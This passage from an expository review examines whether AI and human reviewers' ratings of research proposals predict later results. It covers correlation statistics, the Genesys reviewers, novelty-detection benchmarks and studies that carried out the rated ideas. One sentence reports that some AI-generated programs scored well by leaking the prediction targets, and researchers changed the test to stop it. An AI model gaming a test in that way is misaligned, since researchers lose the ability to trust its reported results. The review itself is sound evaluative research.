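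The case makes the exclusion argument credible, since anyone who had seen only the accepted papers would have concluded that the scores were unrelated to citations. However, it involved people reading finished papers, not language models reading proposals. The 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not trace might also have changed the result. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, so the filter could exclude highly cited work.

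### Noise in the ratings and in the outcome

Random error weakens correlations too. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between candidates. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, Spearman's attenuation formula gives the correlation one should expect to observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability of ratings} \times \text{reliability of outcomes}}$$

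If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the square root of the product of the reliabilities is also 0.5, so a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.15. Researchers often use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by this square root to estimate the true one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does this for a language-model judge.

Noise in a measured outcome limits how strongly any judge's scores can correlate with it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) is an audit that compares judges with workers across occupations. The researchers repeatedly split the workers' ratings for each occupation into random halves. The median correlation between the halves' averages was only 0.049, which implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full set of ratings. A judge that gave every occupation its true value would then correlate at only about √0.093 = 0.30 with the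 workers' averages. For broad families of occupations, where each average draws on more ratings, the reliability was 0.73. The researchers caution that the limit on correlation depends on the formula's assumptions and on an uncertain estimate of reliability.

Nobody knows the corresponding reliabilities for Genesys, though scores near chance on most of the benchmarks suggest that fitness was noisy. Noise and range restriction together weaken a correlation more than either does alone. If the true correlation among all proposals was 0.30 and both reliabilities were 0.5, noise would reduce it to 0.15, and a fivefold reduction in the spread of ratings would reduce it further to 0.03. A study would need about 8,700 accepted designs to reliably detect a correlation that small.

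This does not support the reviewers, because the same corrections apply to the whole interval. Its upper end rises from 0.10 to 0.45 after the correction for range and then to 0.90 after the correction for noise, and its lower end becomes −0.20. On these assumptions, the Genesys data are compatible both with reviewers that were almost perfect and with reviewers that did slight harm.

It is fair to allow for noise in fitness when assessing the reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't cause it. Noise in the ratings, however, is a flaw in the reviewer that affects any laboratory using them. The correlation that a perfectly consistent version of the reviewer would have achieved is relevant to someone who plans to average many reviews of each proposal, but it doesn't describe the single ratings that Genesys used.

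Correcting for noise requires a good estimate of reliability, which is hard to get. A coefficient measured on one set of candidates may not apply to another, because reliability also falls when the candidates are more alike. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge that marked answers against a checklist and got 4.72 per cent of its verdicts wrong. A common reliability coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68 when Zhu changed only how much the answers differed in quality. A reliability estimate from all Genesys proposals would therefore probably be too high for the accepted ones.

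*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) estimated a judge's reliability from three repeated ratings and divided the observed correlation by the square root of that reliability. In a preregistered simulation, this correction failed to recover the correlations built into the data, so the paper withdrew the corrected figure from its abstract and reported the uncorrected one. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes making no correction if a statistical test cannot distinguish the reliability of either measure from zero.

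### Ties and compressed scales

A narrow range of scores is a problem only because rounding then gives many designs the same rating, and the rating cannot show which of them is better. If a judge scores every design between 4.1 and 4.3 but puts them in exactly the right order, ρ is 1, and stretching the scale to run from 1 to 5 would change neither ρ nor *r*. Spearman's ρ gives tied designs the average of the ranks they share, and the shortcut formula based on squared rank differences is no longer exact when there are ties.

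Rounding lowers the correlation surprisingly little if the judge uses all its categories. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.8, *smartcor* (2026) found that standard correlations were about 0.11 too low with three categories and 0.03 too low with nine. The loss is larger when most ratings are the same. Suppose a judge's underlying impressions follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.30 with fitness. If it gives one rating to the half of designs it favours and a lower rating to the rest, the correlation drops to 0.24. If it gives the higher rating only to its top 5 per cent, the correlation drops to 0.14.

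GPT-4o gave only five different ratings in Genesys, so rounding probably lost some information. It can hide a moderate correlation, but it doesn't usually reduce a strong one to near zero, and it doesn't systematically turn a positive correlation negative.

### How a sensible judge can end up with a negative correlation

Selection can produce a negative correlation if it depends on the rating together with something else. Imagine nine proposals, each with a rating of 1, 2 or 3 and a score of 1, 2 or 3 in a cheap pilot test, with every combination occurring once. The two numbers are unrelated. A laboratory goes ahead with the six proposals whose rating and pilot score add up to at least 4:

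| Proposal | Rating | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 2 |
| F | 3 | 3 |

Among these six accepted proposals, the correlation between rating and pilot score is −0.5. A proposal with a low rating needed a good pilot score to get in, but one with a high rating did not. If the final results follow the pilot scores, the highly rated proposals will do worse on average than the low-rated ones, although ratings and results were unrelated among the original nine. Statisticians call this Berkson's effect, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data.

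The effect can even make the correlation negative for a judge with real predictive ability. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants to a university that added up a test score and school grades and admitted the top 20 per cent. Test scores and grades were uncorrelated among applicants but had a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted. The researchers set the correlation between grades and later success at 0.20, and from their assumptions one can calculate that it would be about −0.17 among the admitted students.

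Berkson's effect does not convincingly explain the Genesys result, because its reviewers accepted proposals on the rating alone. The effect is a greater risk in a system like DeepScientist, which chose ideas by a weighted total of usefulness, quality and exploration value. Selecting ideas this way could create a negative correlation between one of those scores and success among the tested ideas.

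The rubric is a likelier explanation, because it rewards innovation and penalises repetition. Small variations on the transformer build on years of refinement, so they may well score better on benchmarks than something new. Suppose two cautious designs get ratings of 4.0 and 4.1 and reach a fitness of 0.61 and 0.63, while two unusual ones get 4.4 and 4.5 and reach 0.58 and 0.60. Within each pair, the higher-rated design has the higher fitness, yet the correlation across all four is −0.67. A reviewer that gave these ratings would be following its instructions, but it would be a mistake to read the ratings as forecasts of fitness, because they are partly for originality.

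Cheng and colleagues remarked that GPT-4o's more conventional proposals led to slightly fitter designs, which fits this explanation. But they published no separate scores for novelty and expected performance, and the overall correlation is so close to zero that there may be no negative relation to explain.

### The verdict on the exclusion argument

The exclusion argument does not make the rating useful for ranking accepted designs. Even if the correlation were 0.10, the upper end of the narrow interval, a rating one standard deviation higher would go with only 0.4 of a percentage point more fitness. Range restriction doesn't change this, because someone choosing among accepted designs has only that restricted range of ratings to go by. Noise in the fitness measurements may explain part of the weak correlation. If their reliability was 0.5, the ratings could have had a correlation of up to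 about 0.14 with the designs' underlying quality, which is still too weak to help much. A single reviewer's ratings might have had a stronger correlation with fitness than the pooled figure.

Whether the rejected proposals would have led to worse designs is unknown. Cheng and colleagues say only that they "may have lower fitness", and the statistics support no stronger claim. With range restriction, a useful filter could still leave a correlation near zero. A useless filter could also leave one, and that explanation doesn't require assuming a fivefold reduction or a curve that levels off at exactly the pass mark.

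Proposers could also revise and resubmit, so some of the low ratings probably belong to early drafts of designs that Genesys later built, and the rejected proposals are not an entirely separate group of bad designs. If revision improved the architecture, the reviewer helped through criticism rather than by filtering. If revision mainly changed the explanation, the draft and the final version would have had similar fitness despite their different ratings. Finding out which happened would require building and training some of the proposals as they stood when the reviewers rejected them.

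## Can a reviewer that does not predict performance still filter for novelty?

Cheng and colleagues also defended their reviewers on grounds that don't depend on how the rejected proposals would have scored. A benchmark measures how well a design performs, not where the idea came from. If Genesys proposed the GPT block again under a new name, the copy would have about the same fitness as the original, and testing it would add nothing to the search. A reviewer that spotted the copy would prevent an unnecessary coding session and training run, even if its ratings didn't predict the fitness of the designs it accepted.

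If that is the reviewer's job, a near-zero correlation with fitness is no failing, though it isn't evidence for the filter either.

GPT-4o's conventional but slightly fitter designs suggest that more novel designs can even be less fit. A reviewer that rejected such conventional proposals would filter well for novelty but lower the average fitness of the designs it accepted. However, Cheng and colleagues don't say how many proposals were like this or how often the reviewers rejected them, and they advise anyone deploying such a system to check proposals by hand.

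### How Genesys looks for repeats

Genesys keeps its past proposals in a searchable library. A separate model turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. When the reviewer searches the library, Genesys returns the four closest proposals at a distance of 0.5 or less.

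The embeddings only determine what the reviewer reads. The reviewer then decides whether the proposal is a repeat and includes that judgment in a single rating with clarity, feasibility and efficiency. A low rating therefore doesn't show whether repetition caused it, and a repeat with other merits could still reach the pass mark of 4.0.

Allowing five attempts may also weaken the filter. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes a repeat one time in five, and the proposer keeps rewording and resubmitting the same idea. If the verdicts are independent, the idea has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing within five attempts. The real figure is probably lower, since a reviewer that recognised the idea once may well recognise it again. The reviewer's criticism may also lead the proposer to change the design itself, as intended.

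### What the filter has to get right

For the argument to work, the judge must identify most repeats and reject few original candidates. It must also do this better than a similarity threshold, which rejects any candidate too similar to an earlier one without using a judge.

A judge's wrong rejections matter more when repeats are rare. Suppose a judge catches 70 per cent of repeats and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of original proposals. If 100 out of 1,000 proposals are repeats, it removes 70 repeats and 90 original proposals. If 500 are repeats, it removes 350 repeats and 50 original proposals.

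Repeats seem to be common when language models generate the candidates. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) ran 150 chains, using 50 different prompts, in which a model altered a small program 300 times in a row. The median chain went through only about ten program skeletons, structures that differ in more than their variables and constants. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a filter that compares programs by the short strings of characters they share. The filter admitted as new between 8.6 and 14.0 per cent of the generated architectures that had passed the system's performance threshold, depending on the model that wrote them. These shares depend heavily on the filter's cut-off, and a stricter one reduced the number admitted to 18.

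### Novelty scores on a five-point scale

The most direct test of whether judges recognise unoriginal ideas is RINoBench, a benchmark introduced in *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026). Schopf and Färber took papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, when its reviewers had to rate novelty explicitly. They kept papers on which the reviewers broadly agreed and converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). A language model condensed each paper into a short research idea. Seven judges, one of them the same model, then scored 277 of these ideas, using the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers per idea for comparison.

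Schopf and Färber measured accuracy with the F1 score, calculated separately for each point on the scale:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the "not novel" category, precision is the share of the judge's "not novel" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of truly "not novel" ideas that the judge labels correctly. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

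The best judge, GPT-5, had a macro F1 of 17.2, which is no better than the score of about 18.5 expected from picking one of the five scores at random on this test set. The judges' scores were off by about one point on average, and the two best judges were off by 0.93. Answering 3 every time would have given an average error of 0.86.

None of the seven judges correctly identified any of the 15 "not novel" ideas. That is a small sample, but they did little better on the 60 ideas in the next category, "marginally novel", where GPT-5 had an F1 of 16.7 and four judges had an F1 of zero. A novelty filter has to give low scores to unoriginal ideas, and these judges almost never did, since most of their scores were 3s and 4s.

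Their written explanations were much better. By an automated count, GPT-5's explanations covered about 90 per cent of the overlaps with earlier work that the human reviewers had mentioned. The judge could evidently describe an idea's overlaps with earlier work and still call it novel.

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) also found that automated reviewers can write well about novelty. They took reviews of 600 conference papers and checked each statement about novelty against the published literature. One automated reviewer, SEA-E, scored higher than the human reviewers, who averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two others, CycleReviewer and DeepReview, scored slightly lower, at 0.79 and 0.77. These scores measure the accuracy of what the reviewers wrote, so a system could score well without ever rejecting a paper that repeats earlier work.

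### Planting a copy and watching the score

Human novelty ratings are themselves a doubtful standard, as Liu and Zhai (2026) showed in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. They used several automated systems to score the 100 papers rated highest for technical novelty and the 100 rated lowest from the same two years of ICLR, again choosing papers on which reviewers agreed. The novelty check from The AI Scientist correlated with the reviewers' ratings at only ρ = 0.18, and several systems correlated negatively. RAG-Novelty reached 0.69.

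RAG-Novelty's success had little to do with novelty. The system asks a language model to rate a paper after searching for similar work. When Liu and Zhai replaced the search results with those for a randomly chosen paper, the correlation stayed at 0.68, so the rating must have come almost entirely from the paper's own title and abstract. The reviewers' novelty ratings were also closely tied to their general opinion of a paper. In 93.5 per cent of cases, the high-novelty papers were accepted and the low-novelty ones rejected. A judge that can predict acceptance could therefore appear to recognise novelty. The same problem probably affects the labels in RINoBench.

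In their main test, which uses no human ratings, Liu and Zhai score a paper's novelty against a pool of earlier papers, then add a copy of the paper to the pool and score it again. The second score should be lower because the pool now contains the paper's content. In other versions, they add a paraphrase instead, or scatter a quarter of the paper's claims across other papers in the pool. The table shows how often each system's score fell.

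| System | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Word overlap (the AutoResearchClaw system) | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Claim-by-claim comparison (NovaScore) | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| The AI Scientist's novelty check | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| RAG-Novelty | 28% | 26% | 24% |

This test counts an unchanged score as a failure, and RAG-Novelty's whole-number ratings stayed the same for more than half of the papers. But a judge that usually fails to react to a word-for-word copy would still be useless as a novelty filter. The AI Scientist's check did better. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might do better still.

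Simple embedding distance caught copies and paraphrases better than either of the language-model judges in the table. Another system, OpenNovelty, uses a language model to assess each paper's contributions and cite the earlier work that anticipates them. In a smaller test on 100 papers from two fields, it identified every exact copy, at least 96 per cent of the paraphrases and more than three quarters of the cases with scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 papers without a planted copy. A language model can therefore recognise repeats if the procedure requires it to compare specific contributions with specific sources.

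Embedding distance did badly on real disputes about novelty. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had challenged a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding the named work to the pool lowered the embedding score in only 25 per cent of these cases, because the score depends on the nearest paper and the named work was typically the eighth nearest. A judge that reads several similar papers could catch some of these cases, but Genesys returns only the four nearest proposals. If the same pattern held in its library, the reviewer would often not see the earlier proposal that called the new one's novelty into question.

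### Where expert judgments differ

Some repeats are harder to define than copies, because a proposal can be literally new but so close to an earlier one that an expert would see no point in testing it. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) studied this problem in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They reconstructed the research questions behind published computer-science papers, gave language models the earlier work those papers built on, and had each model write five questions of its own.

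Two experts then compared 50 of the authors' questions with GPT-5.5's best questions, without knowing which was which, and chose the less obvious one in each pair. One expert chose the authors' question in 78 per cent of pairs and the other in 56 per cent. Of two language-model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82 per cent of pairs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52 per cent.

The judges' figures exaggerate the disagreement. Each figure compares the author's question with whichever of the five generated questions that judge scored highest. A judge that scored at random, with no ties, would prefer a generated question five times out of six, or 83 per cent of the time. The experts saw only one generated question per case, so their preferences don't have this problem, and they tended to choose the author's question.

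The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and looked like small changes to a background paper. Embedding similarity did not show this, since the authors' questions were slightly closer to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were. But when the researchers asked Gemini to rate how tightly each question was bound to a single source, from 0 (broadest) to 3, GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the authors' averaged 0.47. A separate, precisely worded question about repetition may therefore work better than a general request to rate novelty.

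The largest comparison with experts covers other sciences. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent preprints. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Three language-model judges rated hypotheses on the same 1-to-9 scale, and none correlated with the scientists above *r* = 0.35 on novelty or any other quality.

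The judges' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, much as they did in Genesys and RINoBench. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. Bao and colleagues also tested whether various methods could tell which of two hypotheses the scientist had rated as more novel, using 5,000 pairs. All the existing methods, including simple measures of word overlap and semantic distance, scored close to chance. A model the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings did better, at 69 per cent for biology and 64 per cent for social science. For comparison, conference reviewers agree about 61 per cent of the time on which of two papers is better. Expert opinion on novelty is thus partly predictable, though general-purpose judges predict it poorly.

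This study provides little evidence about catching repeats, because the researchers sent each scientist the five hypotheses that differed most from one another, which removed most near-duplicates before rating began. It does cast doubt on using novelty scores to rank ideas that have already passed a filter. In another study of generated ideas, those with higher novelty ratings were less likely to resemble papers published later.

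### Searches with the filter switched on and off

A more practical test is to run the same search with and without a novelty filter and compare the results. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) did this with *ShinkaEvolve*, a system that evolves computer programs. Whenever a language model writes a new program, ShinkaEvolve compares the program's embedding with those of earlier programs in the same part of the population. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, it asks another language model whether the new program is meaningfully different. If the answer is no, it doesn't run the program.

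Lange and colleagues tested three versions on a geometry problem in which the program has to fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. Rejecting programs by embedding similarity alone gave substantially better results than accepting everything. Adding the language-model judge improved the results only marginally more, and the researchers concluded that embedding similarity was already an effective measure of novelty. They don't report how many distinct programs each version produced.

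The ShinkaEvolve experiment is good evidence for filtering out repeats, at least on one problem, but it gives little support for using a judge. However, its judge checks only programs that the similarity threshold has flagged, so it can keep an original program that looks like an old one but can't catch an old idea in code that looks new. The Genesys reviewer is supposed to catch that kind of repeat, and the experiment doesn't test whether a judge can.

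In *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), a novelty filter maintained variety, while selecting for measured accuracy guided the search towards better designs. A language model writes neural-network architectures and then trains on its own successful ones. To count as successful, an architecture must reach 40 per cent accuracy after one round of training and pass the novelty filter, which rejects architectures that share too much text with earlier ones. When the researchers turned off the filter, the new architectures were still acceptably accurate, but their code became less diverse. When they kept the filter and dropped the accuracy requirement, accuracy improved less than it did with both.

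A novelty filter can also improve performance. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that evolves language models together with the tasks used to test them. Without a novelty filter for the tasks, performance was significantly worse for groups of eight models (*p* = 0.02), but not for groups of three (*p* = 0.12). The estimated loss was larger for the groups of three but less certain, so the two results don't conflict. In the groups of eight, removing the filter that screens out gibberish tasks lowered performance about twice as much as removing the novelty filter.

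Cheng and colleagues never ran Genesys without its proposal reviewer. The closest experiment removed the observer, which checks the code for novelty as well as quality. Of 100 proposals, 92 led to valid code with the observer and 89 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code counted as valid if it passed the automatic checks, which an exact copy of an old design would also pass. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the observer's qualitative role in assessing novelty, which Cheng and colleagues say is important. The version of Genesys without access to the literature doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect either, because the proposer also lost a source of ideas.

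The existing Genesys data could partly answer this question. The system assigned reviewers at random, and the two o1 models were much stricter than the other two. If the reviewers were filtering out repeats, the designs the o1 models accepted should resemble earlier designs less often than those the other two accepted. Cheng and colleagues compared the designs' fitness and cost across reviewers, but not their originality.

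### What a working filter would be worth

Savings from not running repeated proposals are the easiest benefit to estimate. In Genesys, the proposal stage costs $6.09 and coding costs $22.54. Even if the reviewer accounted for the whole cost of the proposal stage, it would pay for itself in coding costs alone by stopping repeats that made up 27 per cent of proposals. That rate is plausible, given how often language models repeat themselves. But an embedding comparison costs far less than a review, so the reviewer's added benefit comes only from repeats that a similarity threshold would miss, and nobody has counted those in Genesys.

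Wrongly rejected proposals would reduce the savings. Of the five best Genesys designs, a transformer with modified attention had the highest average at 350 million parameters, and a variant of Mamba2 had the highest at 125 million. A reviewer too strict about variations on known architectures might have rejected both.

The case for diversity is better supported, although the evidence comes from simple similarity filters in other systems. Genesys produced a good deal of apparent variety, with the median unit appearing in only one design. But there was no run without the reviewer, so we can't tell whether the reviewer was responsible. A unit with a new name and new code may also do much the same thing as an old one.

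The scientific value of an original design is harder to assess. A new mechanism might work better at a larger scale or inspire a better design later, but Cheng and colleagues present no measurements of either effect. An original design with poor benchmark scores also had little chance of influencing the rest of the search, because Genesys chose most parents from among the fittest designs and chose weaker ones only about 15 per cent of the time.

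## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

Even if an AI reviewer's ratings are only weakly related to measured fitness, a person might do no better, because it may be impossible to tell from a proposal how well it will work. The best evidence on human raters comes from *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, in which three researchers took ideas that experts had already rated, paid other researchers to carry out 43 of them, and asked experts to rate the finished projects.

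### The first ratings

The ideas and the first set of ratings come from an earlier experiment by the same team, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The team asked 49 researchers for one idea each about new ways of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics, and a language-model judge ranked them. Another model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

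The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the model and 4.68 for the experts. The experts may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (*r* = 0.85) and novelty (0.73), and somewhat less with expected effectiveness (0.64). They had almost no correlation with feasibility (0.10), even though the feasibility scores varied as much as the others. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the classification 56 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent. The best of five AI judges reached 53 per cent. These percentages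 seem to rest on only about 60 ideas, too few to tell whether the people or the AI judges were better.

### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

For the second study, the team randomly assigned each participant an idea on a topic the participant had chosen. 43 researchers completed a project, 24 with an idea from the model and 19 with an idea from an expert. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper and handed in the code. 58 experts reviewed the projects blind, and each project received four or five reviews.

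Liu and colleagues raised the problem of differences in implementers' skill, but random assignment keeps these from systematically favouring one group. The reviewers found the two groups' projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.42 out of 10 for the model's and 6.48 for the experts') and gave their code the same average score. People with a model's idea spent fewer hours on it than people with an expert's (94 against 113), although they reported knowing the topic slightly better.

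The table shows the average scores before and after the ideas were carried out. The last column gives the *p*-value for the difference between the two groups' changes, corrected for testing several scores.

| Score (1–10) | Model ideas before | Model ideas after | Change | Expert ideas before | Expert ideas after | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 0.025 |
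| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 0.004 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' on all four measures before they were carried out, but lower on all four afterwards. There is good evidence that the model's scores fell more, but not that the ranking reversed. When each idea's reviews were averaged into one score, none of the differences between the groups after execution was significant (*p* from 0.18 to 0.59). Counting all 181 reviews separately made the experts' lead significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about its group. The researchers acknowledge that they could not confirm their preregistered hypothesis that the two groups'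 final scores would differ.

Luck may account for part of the 1.88-point fall in the effectiveness score. The 24 model ideas had scored 6.0 before execution, while the model's ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. New reviewers would probably have scored these 24 somewhat lower even without seeing any results, which could explain up to half a point of the fall.

Neither group did especially well. Their average effectiveness scores were 4.13 and 4.78. On the review form, a 3 means that a method mostly matched existing ones, and a 5 means mixed results with small gains.

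### Did the first ratings pick out the better ideas?

A fall in the average says nothing about whether the ratings ranked the ideas correctly. If every model idea had lost exactly two points, the first ratings would have correlated perfectly with the second. The paper's appendix gives the actual correlations, idea by idea:

| Score | *r* among 24 model ideas | *r* among 19 expert ideas |
|---|---|---|
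| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

All eight correlations are weak and, with so few ideas, very imprecise. For the overall score, Fisher's formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.48 to 0.32 for the model's ideas and −0.32 to 0.57 for the experts'. Even the −0.32 for excitement, which the researchers call moderately negative, has an interval that includes zero. Combining the two groups' correlations for the overall score gives about 0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.33. The ratings given before the ideas were carried out therefore can't have strongly predicted the ratings given afterwards, though they may have predicted them modestly.

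Noise in the first ratings probably weakened their correlation with the later ones. Each idea had only two to four reviewers, who agreed little more often than chance, so their average could not have correlated strongly with any other measure. Human experts who rated ideas from the text alone have not clearly done better than AI judges, which is a reason to be careful when blaming an AI judge for a correlation near zero. But random noise would not explain why the reviewers overrated the model's ideas in particular.

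### Why the model's ideas lost more

The people who carried out the ideas might have made them worse by changing them. The researchers recorded every change, an average of 3.1 for each of the model's ideas and 2.9 for each of the experts'. All the changes were to details of the experiments, such as using newer models, adding baselines (existing methods to compare against) or filling in missing prompts. Some corrected mistakes in the proposal, such as a call for a dataset that did not exist in one of the model's ideas. Since the numbers were similar and the core methods stayed the same, these changes are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

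To save time and money, participants replaced human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the model's ideas and none of the experts'. In one case, a reviewer had praised the plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for lacking human evaluation. These replacements do not explain why the model's ideas fell further in score than the experts'. When the six ideas are left out, the average fall in the overall score for the model's remaining 18 is 2.01, slightly more than before, and the difference from the experts' ideas is still significant.

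The researchers favor the explanation that reviewers of the completed projects could see evidence that reviewers of the proposals had to imagine. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a paper's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out", but that it would deserve acceptance if they succeeded. Almost all reviewers of the completed projects considered the results. They also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

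That explains why scores would change, but not why the experts' ideas scored about the same as before on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. Perhaps experts only propose methods that fit their experience of what tends to work, while a model can write an equally persuasive case without that experience. The study doesn't test this. The first reviewers overestimated the effectiveness of the model's ideas by nearly two points and that of the experts' ideas by almost nothing. If the reversal is real, a laboratory that used the first reviewers' ratings to choose between the two groups would have favoured the wrong one.

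### Newer models and proposals

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and all the ideas concerned prompting, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models or other kinds of research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a more recent blind comparison in which reviewers rated AI proposals, which nobody had carried out, below research papers from 2026. In both sets of results, the proposals trailed most on expected success, by 15 and 26 points, compared with about 11 points on the overall rating. Reviewers may have become more sceptical of AI proposals, but the comparison was also harder, because published papers are a more selective group than ideas written within ten days. The blinding was also imperfect, since the share of reviews that labelled a document as AI-generated was 46 to 49 percentage points higher for the AI proposals than for the papers.

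Experts may also have come to value concrete detail more. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared complete proposals from different AI systems, and a system's standing on overall quality was especially close to its standing on specificity. All the criteria correlated with one another above 0.95. These correlations compare systems, so they don't contradict the near-zero correlation between overall score and feasibility for individual ideas in 2024.

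AI judges also have trouble telling tested ideas from untested ones. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) took early versions of 26 research ideas and prepared two revisions of each. One described the work that was later carried out, with the results removed, and the other was a language model's rewrite that nobody had tried. A choice counted only if the judge preferred the same revision in both orders. On overall quality, the judge chose the tested revision 13 times and the untested rewrite 10 times. On effectiveness, it chose the tested revision 10 times and the rewrite 13 times. The rewrites were longer, which may have helped them. Some may also have been better ideas, and since nobody tried them, Li and Chen can't count a preference for the rewrite as an error of prediction.

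Groups of ideas that people rate equally can also produce different results when carried out. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for plausible combinations of concepts that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. Its ideas got the same average human rating as those of the strongest competing method. An automated research system then carried out ideas from each method, and the new method's reports ranked first in blind evaluations. The comparison is between methods, so it doesn't show whether higher-rated ideas led to better reports.

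### Running the ideas automatically

The second scores in the execution study were still opinions, though better informed. The 43 projects used different tasks and baselines, so no single benchmark result could rank them all. Other studies, such as *HindSight* (2026), look at later publications instead of collecting a second rating. Another option is to give every idea the same task and measure the result with a program.

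Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested research ideas from language models on two tasks. The first was to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes, measured by its prediction error on new text (lower is better). The second was to improve a method for teaching a model to solve maths problems, measured by accuracy. For each idea, a language model modified a working program, and the system ran the experiment and recorded the score. Three models each produced 800 ideas for the first task and 500 for the second, over successive rounds in which they could learn from earlier results.

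Most of these ideas did not help. On the maths task, the starting method scored 48.0 per cent. Ideas that ran successfully averaged between 44 and 49 per cent, depending on the model and the type of idea, but the best scored 69.4 per cent. On the first task, GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms had an average error of 3.89, compared with 3.26 for the starting program, but its best idea had an error of 3.17. Because the results varied so much, even a moderately accurate judge could save many experiments.

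In at least one case, an idea's plausibility was a poor guide to its result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same question. This closely resembled a method in a recently published paper, so a reviewer who knew the paper would have had good reason to rate the idea highly. When tested, the idea reached 19.2 per cent accuracy, less than half that of the unmodified method. This was one implementation in one setting, so it doesn't refute the published method.

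Automatically measured results can also be wrong. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the maths task, 84 per cent ran successfully, but only 42 per cent did when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. Complicated ideas failed more often, so a judge that scored ambitious proposals highly could look worse than it was. During development, some programs also scored well by giving the model access to the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to change the test to prevent this.

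Si and colleagues ran experiments on the ideas without first having a judge rate them, and they report no comparison between judged promise and results. They have released the ideas with their experimental scores, so others could have a judge rate the ideas and compare the ratings with those scores. The ideas from later rounds would need careful handling because some mention settings that had already proved successful, which would hint at the result to the judge. The earlier execution study had suggested training predictors that need little compute on past results, and other researchers have trained models to pick the better of two ideas.

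*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (November 2026) has both expectations and measurements, though for hypotheses rather than whole research projects. It checks language models' proposals against measured results from two existing benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 for neural-network designs and HPOBench for training settings. In one of the versions it compares, the model reads the results of about 100 low-compute experiments before it proposes anything.

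## Idea ratings compared with later papers and citations

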